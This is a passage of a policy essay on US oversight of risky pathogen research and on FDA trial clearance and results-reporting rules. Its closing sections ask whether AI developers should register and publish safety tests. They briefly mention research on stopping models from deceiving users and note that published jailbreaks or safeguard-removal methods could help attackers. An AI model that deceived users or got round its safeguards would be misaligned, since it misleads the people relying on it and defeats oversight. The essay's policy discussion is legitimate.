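The framework that replaced the pause covered projects likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". If the NIH wanted to fund one, it would send the proposal to a committee in its parent department, Health and Human Services. The committee would consider, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Much surveillance and vaccine work was exempt. Experts welcomed the framework, though some wanted to know how researchers should publish dangerous results, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

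By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. In 2018 it cleared two influenza projects, one led by Fouchier and one by Kawaoka, whose bird flu work had stopped in 2014. The department did not announce the decisions, and the public learned of them from the journal *Science* in February 2019. The department kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby objected that outsiders could not judge whether the committee had weighed the risks properly.

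In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so NIH staff had to decide for themselves which projects to refer. This may explain why there were only three reviews in five years, though it could also be that very little research was dangerous enough to need one.

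One project they did not refer involved bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The NIH judged that the work fell outside the framework, but told the American organisation that held the grant to report any unexpected increase in viral growth. The department's inspector general later found that the NIH had not followed up properly when a progress report was almost two years late. After the pandemic began, the Wuhan institute refused to cooperate with its American partner, so investigators could not retrieve the records, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. Whatever the origin of the pandemic, the case shows that a funding condition does little good if the funder cannot check the laboratory notebooks.

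A federal advisory board recommended in 2023 that the review cover more pathogens and that surveillance and vaccine work lose its blanket exemption. The government published a broader policy in May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare. The policy had two categories, one for research that somebody could easily misuse and one for research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It banned federal funding for both in seven countries, including China and Russia, according to West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*.

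On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The NIH told its grant holders to check their current projects and paused 40 of those projects. About half were on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

### The ban of July 2026

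The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that is intended to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
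- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it hardier or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The policy has no list of pathogens, so the rule could apply to any pathogen. It also has no waiver. A national review body considers "potential" cases, but only to make sure they fall outside the ban. In an emergency, or for work critical to national security, officials can ask the body to decide within 30 days, but the ban still applies.

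Suppose a university team wants a federal grant to find out how a new tuberculosis drug works. A standard method is to expose the bacteria to the drug, grow the survivors and see which genes have changed. The survivors are resistant to the drug, and drug resistance is the third outcome on the list.

Before applying, the team leader must state in writing whether the project may fall within the definition. If it may, she and a committee of at least five experts at her university write a short analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to keep it outside the ban. The national body then has to make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and the agency decides. The policy provides no appeal, and the team gets no money while it waits.

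Ninety days is only about 5% of a five-year grant, and the team's larger problem is predicting the decision. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so the team might expect approval, but the policy defines serious harm to include damage to trade as well as overloaded hospitals. Reviewers may weigh the chance of a new medicine against that harm, though the policy does not explain how. In effect, officials now make this judgement when they interpret the definition of serious harm, rather than when they consider a waiver, as they did before.

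The policy tries to resolve an old ambiguity by defining when an experiment has the "potential" for an outcome. It does if relevant experts would give the outcome more than a trivial likelihood, even if they were not confident it would happen. This excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely, although experts could still disagree about what is trivial.

| Design choice | Pause of 2014 | Framework of 2017 | Policy of 2026 |
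|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Work likely to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Any biological agent, if a listed outcome could seriously harm society |
| Decision-maker | Head of the funding agency | Department committee advises; funder decides | National body advises; funder decides |
| Deadline and default decision | None; no new money | None; no new money | 90 days if practicable; no new money |
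| Exemptions | Most tests on natural viruses | Much surveillance and vaccine work | Most work done only by computer |
| Waiver | If urgently necessary for health or security | None; approval case by case | None for prohibited work |

Researchers also have to watch for unexpected results. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. A reviewer would probably have cleared their original plan. Under the 2026 policy, an American team with a similar result would have to stop work at once and tell the funder within 24 hours.

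A team that fails to recognise such a result could lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Its university could also face penalties. A scientist with a borderline project therefore has a strong reason to drop it, as does the university that has to certify her application.

### What was in force in December

The ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research already applies, but the system for clearing borderline projects is not fully in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, keeps all flagged projects paused until the agency issues its own requirements. The government's policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating the review body and 17 November for guidance to universities, although another passage gives agencies until 16 January 2027. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance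 by early December. Projects it paused in mid-2025 have waited about a year and a half for a review that may not have begun.

To clear the backlog of 40 projects within 90 days, the new body would have to decide about three a week, which is how many the earlier committee decided in five years. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is harmless. If researchers filed 5,000 of these a year, auditing a quarter would mean checking 1,250, or about five every working day.

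The body will be more open than its predecessor. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, though it may leave out sensitive details.

Privately funded work remains legal, though universities that take federal money for life science must report each year on any dangerous projects of this kind. Jones Day (2026) notes that the government would need a new law to stop this research everywhere.

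### Surveillance, vaccines and the risk of escape

Many microbiologists think the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology argued it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather pay for safer facilities and better training than prohibit work that could help detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

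The paused projects partly support this complaint. Huxiu reports that officials also stopped antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. By its own terms, the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but a vaccine researcher may need to know how a virus escapes immunity before she has a product to develop.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of risky experiments, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He approves of sending doubtful cases to reviewers, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do, and of making the lead scientist responsible, since she knows the work best. His argument is strongest for experiments like those on bird flu, where a single escape could kill millions and surveillance teams might never find the same mutations in the wild.

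Lipsitch, who has also argued for stricter control, is less satisfied with the policy, warning that it could prove too lax or too strict depending on how officials apply it. A narrower ban on making potential pandemic viruses more transmissible would have addressed much of the concern about escape without covering routine work on tuberculosis.

### Viruses designed on a computer

The 2026 policy treats computer work differently from laboratory work. Researchers do not need the national body's approval to spend federal money on training an AI model on biological data or using one to design a new microbe. This exemption does not apply if the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A university could therefore train a model of virus genomes on its own, but might lose its funding if it did the same work with a laboratory in China.

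The policy applies again once a proposal includes plans to make the microbe. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria. The team could have trained the models and generated the genomes without a review, but it would have had to consider the seven outcomes before growing the viruses with federal money. A virus that attacks only bacteria still counts as a biological agent because the definition includes harm to any living organism. The experiment would probably pass because it is unlikely to cause serious harm to society.

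Federally funded computational biologists must still state in their applications that they have checked for dangerous work, because the policy's definition of life science includes bioinformatics. A company that trains a biological model with its own money has no such duty unless it also takes federal research funds.

The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. The policy gives this group no power to approve or stop a model.

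The select-agent rules do not fill the gap. They cover physical DNA or RNA that can produce a listed virus, but not a genome stored as a computer file. A newly designed virus may not be on the list. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* also points out that the rules cover only whole genomes, not shorter sequences that could be dangerous.

A published computer design for a virus could let someone else skip the most difficult part of making a weapon. A reviewer who sees the project only when the researchers want to grow the virus cannot undo that publication. These risks weigh against the good case for exempting computer work from review, which is that a file cannot infect a laboratory worker and most biological models help with ordinary medicine.

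The exemption is also of limited use to safety researchers. A team could test, without a review, whether a model proposes changes that seem likely to make a virus more transmissible. But finding out whether the changes work would require making the virus, and the policy prohibits federal funding for that. The team would instead have to estimate the danger from computer predictions or from experiments on harmless relatives of the virus.

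## Clinical trials: thirty-day clearance and mandatory results reporting

The pathogen projects that the NIH paused in 2025 stay blocked until a reviewer acts, but US law lets a trial of a new medicine begin 30 days after its sponsor applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects. The sponsor is the company or person responsible for the trial. A separate law requires sponsors to publish the results of most trials, and officials can fine those who don't or withhold their grants. The 30-day rule has worked much better than the duty to publish, which the government has barely enforced.

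### Permission to begin

A company normally needs FDA approval to ship a new drug across state lines, and it needs evidence from trials to get that approval. But it can't run the trials without shipping the drug to hospitals. An investigational new drug application, once in effect, lets the company ship the drug for trials before it is approved. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online copy of the regulation, describes such a drug as exempt from the approval requirement. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to a waiver than an exemption, because the sponsor has to apply.

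The application contains the trial plan, details of how the drug is made, animal test results and a brochure for the doctors running the trial. University researchers depend on the drug's supplier for much of this. According to *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs*, some suppliers don't offer their brochure, so the researcher has to write one.

Specialists in manufacturing, toxicology and medicine then have 30 days to look for a reason to stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for holding a phase 1 trial, the first small test in people. They include an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, a misleading brochure and too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can also hold a larger, later trial if the design clearly can't meet the trial's objectives.

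In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the 30 days. Just over half of those became active within a year, after a median of 111 days on hold. Companies and research applicants each submitted about half of the applications and received about half of the holds.

Holds have since become more common. The FDA imposed 747 in 2022, including holds on trials already under way, compared with an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016. Much of the increase came from a rise in applications. Between 2014 and 2021 holds rose 66% and applications 43%, so there were about 16% more holds per application.

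After the FDA places a hold, a trial can no longer proceed just because the agency hasn't replied. The sponsor must answer every objection and wait for the FDA to lift the hold. The agency kept a 30-day deadline for replying to sponsors when it revised its procedures in 2018, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018).

The FDA keeps applications confidential, so the public usually hears of a hold only if the company announces it. On 2 November, Bright Minds Biosciences (2026) announced a partial hold on a planned trial of a drug for severe epilepsy. The FDA's main reasons were toxicity in mice and too little data to justify treating children. The company believes the drug did not cause the problems in the mice, but it can't start the trial on that basis.

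### Why silence as consent matters

When work stays blocked until a reviewer decides, an overcautious reviewer can easily stall. Under the 30-day rule, if a reviewer leaves a dangerous application unread, the trial will begin, and the reviewer may share the blame if a volunteer dies. To stop the trial, the FDA must explain its grounds in writing within 30 days of the hold, and the sponsor can dispute them. The reviewer still gains nothing from the benefit *B*, but delaying a trial now takes work and leaves a record.

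Reviewers short of time could get around the deadline by imposing a hold for lack of information. The 2013 figures suggest that they did not do this often, and many of the gaps they found were real. Seven applications lacked all or major parts of the section on how the drug was made.

An overloaded office might instead let a bad trial through. The FDA can limit the damage by imposing a hold at any time, and a phase 1 trial usually involves fewer than 100 people. Treating silence as consent is much riskier for work that nobody can stop once it has begun.

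Two other features make the 30-day wait tolerable. International guidelines set out the expected tests, so reviewers can quickly spot a missing one. One application also covers a whole programme, so a sponsor can add another trial without a new 30-day wait once it has sent the FDA the plan and an ethics board has approved it.

### The duty to publish

A sponsor that publishes only its successes can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, each using a statistical test that gives a false positive one time in 20. On average, one team will find an effect. If only that team publishes, doctors won't know about the 19 failures.

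Companies have also faced accusations of hiding evidence of harm. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cites GlaxoSmithKline's 2004 settlement of a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trial results. Those results showed that the company's antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and to post results there within a year of collecting the last measurement of the main outcome. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) describes these results as tables showing who took part, the outcomes, any statistical tests and the side effects. The law excludes phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors can get more time if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

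Officials did not publish the detailed rule on which trials the law covers until late 2016. It took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it came due a year later, more than a decade after Congress passed the law. In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

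A sponsor that misses the deadline may receive a warning letter and then a formal notice, each of which gives it 30 days to respond. After that, the FDA "generally intends" to seek a fine, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The law set the maximum at $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, points out that the NIH can also withhold or deny grants to anyone who has failed to report earlier trials. Like other grant conditions, this threat matters mainly to universities.

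| Design choice | Permission to begin a trial | Duty to publish results |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Giving people an unapproved drug | Completing a covered trial |
| Decision-maker | Usually the director of an FDA review division | FDA for fines; funding agencies for grants |
| Deadline and default decision | 30 days; silence lets the trial begin | One year; results stay missing unless the sponsor or officials act |
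| Exemptions | Some low-risk studies of drugs already on sale | Phase 1 drug trials; small device feasibility studies |
| Conditions attached | Reporting serious side effects to the FDA | Results in standard tables |
| Appeal | Ombudsman and dispute procedure | A hearing before any fine |

### Who reported

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials whose results were identifiably due under the new rule by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and at all for 2,686 (63.8%). The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

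The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. After adjusting for other differences between the trials, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. If universities reported 30% of their trials on time, for example, that would mean about 56% for companies. The odds were about 12 times as high for the most experienced sponsors as for the smallest. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

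Trial results missing from the registry are sometimes published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had results somewhere within five years, usually in a journal. DeVito and colleagues argue, however, that registry entries are often more complete than journal articles and are sometimes the only published record.

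Reporting has improved since then, although estimates of how much differ. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. An independent tracker put the share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The comparable figure in 2019 was about 36%.

The FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March, covering over 3,000 trials. Formal action is much rarer, at about two notices a year. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance* listed eight sponsors that had received formal notices, and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

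UAEM found that the notices usually led to compliance, which suggests that the FDA should send more. TranspariMED, a campaign group that had proposed mass reminders, blames the wording of the law for how few the agency sends. Officials have to examine each trial's file to find out whether the duty to report applies. The FDA has described automated email as a cheaper alternative. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania would rather the agency simply impose fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

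Sponsors do better with studies that the FDA requires when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports that sponsors had completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. These sponsors have a product on sale, so they may be better organised, and they also have more to lose by annoying the regulator. By contrast, missing results from an earlier trial are not among the listed grounds for holding a sponsor's next one.

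### What publication costs

Sponsors must keep track of deadlines, clean the data and get records from every hospital involved, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). A large company can give this work to a permanent team, while a doctor who runs one trial has to learn the system to use it once. That may explain much of the gap between large and small sponsors. Writing up a treatment that didn't work also does little for an academic's career.

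Mandatory reporting also benefits competitors. When a company spends years finding out that a drug doesn't work, its rivals learn this for free and can avoid the same mistake. This is good for patients and science, but it reduces the reward for trying something risky. The law limits this effect by excluding phase 1 trials and allowing companies to delay reporting results for unapproved products.

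### A 30-day rule for AI

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador compares AI with medicine in 1937, when an American company sold a liquid drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The drug contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required evidence of safety before a drug could go on sale, and Salvador wants a similar requirement for the largest AI models.

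The 30-day rule for drug trials is a better model for small AI experiments than for the release of powerful models. It would suit a test of a tutoring program in a few schools, which officials could stop if it went badly, and some EU countries already have such a rule for real-world tests. It would be a bad way to decide whether a company may publish the weights of a dangerous model, because the copies could not be recalled after a late objection. Officials reviewing AI applications would also find it harder than drug reviewers do to finish in 30 days, since they have no agreed list of tests to check an application against.

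### Should AI developers have to publish?

Compulsory publication would help safety research most by revealing which methods failed. Suppose four companies each spend three months on the same unsuccessful technique for stopping a model from deceiving its users. If the first company had to publish its results, the other three could save nine months in total. Outsiders now see mainly what companies choose to release. Anthropic admitted the limits of its agents' method for supervising stronger models, but people outside the company can't tell how many failures it left out.

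If a developer registered its planned safety tests before training a model, readers could see which results were missing. The developer would also find it harder to run a test five times and report only the most reassuring result.

A drug trial has a clear beginning and end, but an AI laboratory may run hundreds of small experiments in a week. Registering all of them would waste researchers' time and make the important results hard to find. A workable rule might cover only the tests a company relies on to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and exempt early experiments, as the drug law exempts phase 1 trials.

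The strongest objection is that some AI results are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak or a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards could help an attacker the day it was published. The tables on ClinicalTrials.gov suggest a partial solution, because they show how patients fared without explaining how to make the drug. A developer could similarly report what it tested, how many attempts it made and how often the safeguards failed, while keeping the prompts secret. If the failure rate alone would attract attackers, the developer could get time to fix the safeguards before reporting, such as the 90 days in the safe-harbour proposal.

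Leaving out the method does not always help. The graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940 was valuable for the result itself. An announcement that a new training method had halved costs would send competitors looking for it, even without details.

Developers could report results like these to a regulator in confidence. Officials could then act on a danger, but other researchers would still repeat the failed experiments, and nobody could check whether the officials had understood the evidence. Drug companies have also been able to mislead investors about what the regulator told them. Since July 2025 the FDA has published more than 200 of its drug rejection letters, with trade secrets removed. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* said that companies can no longer easily misrepresent why the FDA rejected their drugs.

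Publishing a regulator's correspondence can make companies less open with it. In RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*, the lawyer Eva Temkin argues that the FDA breaks its own rules when it publishes letters about unapproved drugs. An AI company might likewise tell officials less if it expected them to publish the conversation. The FDA is still moving towards openness, and *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) reports that its October plans also cover inspection records.

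The FRONTIER Act would combine publication with confidential reporting. It would not require companies to publish a safety technique that failed in the laboratory, so the four companies in the example could keep repeating one another's work.

A duty to report AI test results would be easier to enforce than the drug law, provided it clearly stated which tests it covered, because there are only a few frontier developers. Fines would have to be much larger. At $10,000 a day, a company would pay about $3.7 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of revenue for a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Officials could instead refuse to let a company release its next model until it had posted its overdue results. That would add another approval gate, but the company would only have to upload a table of results to pass it.
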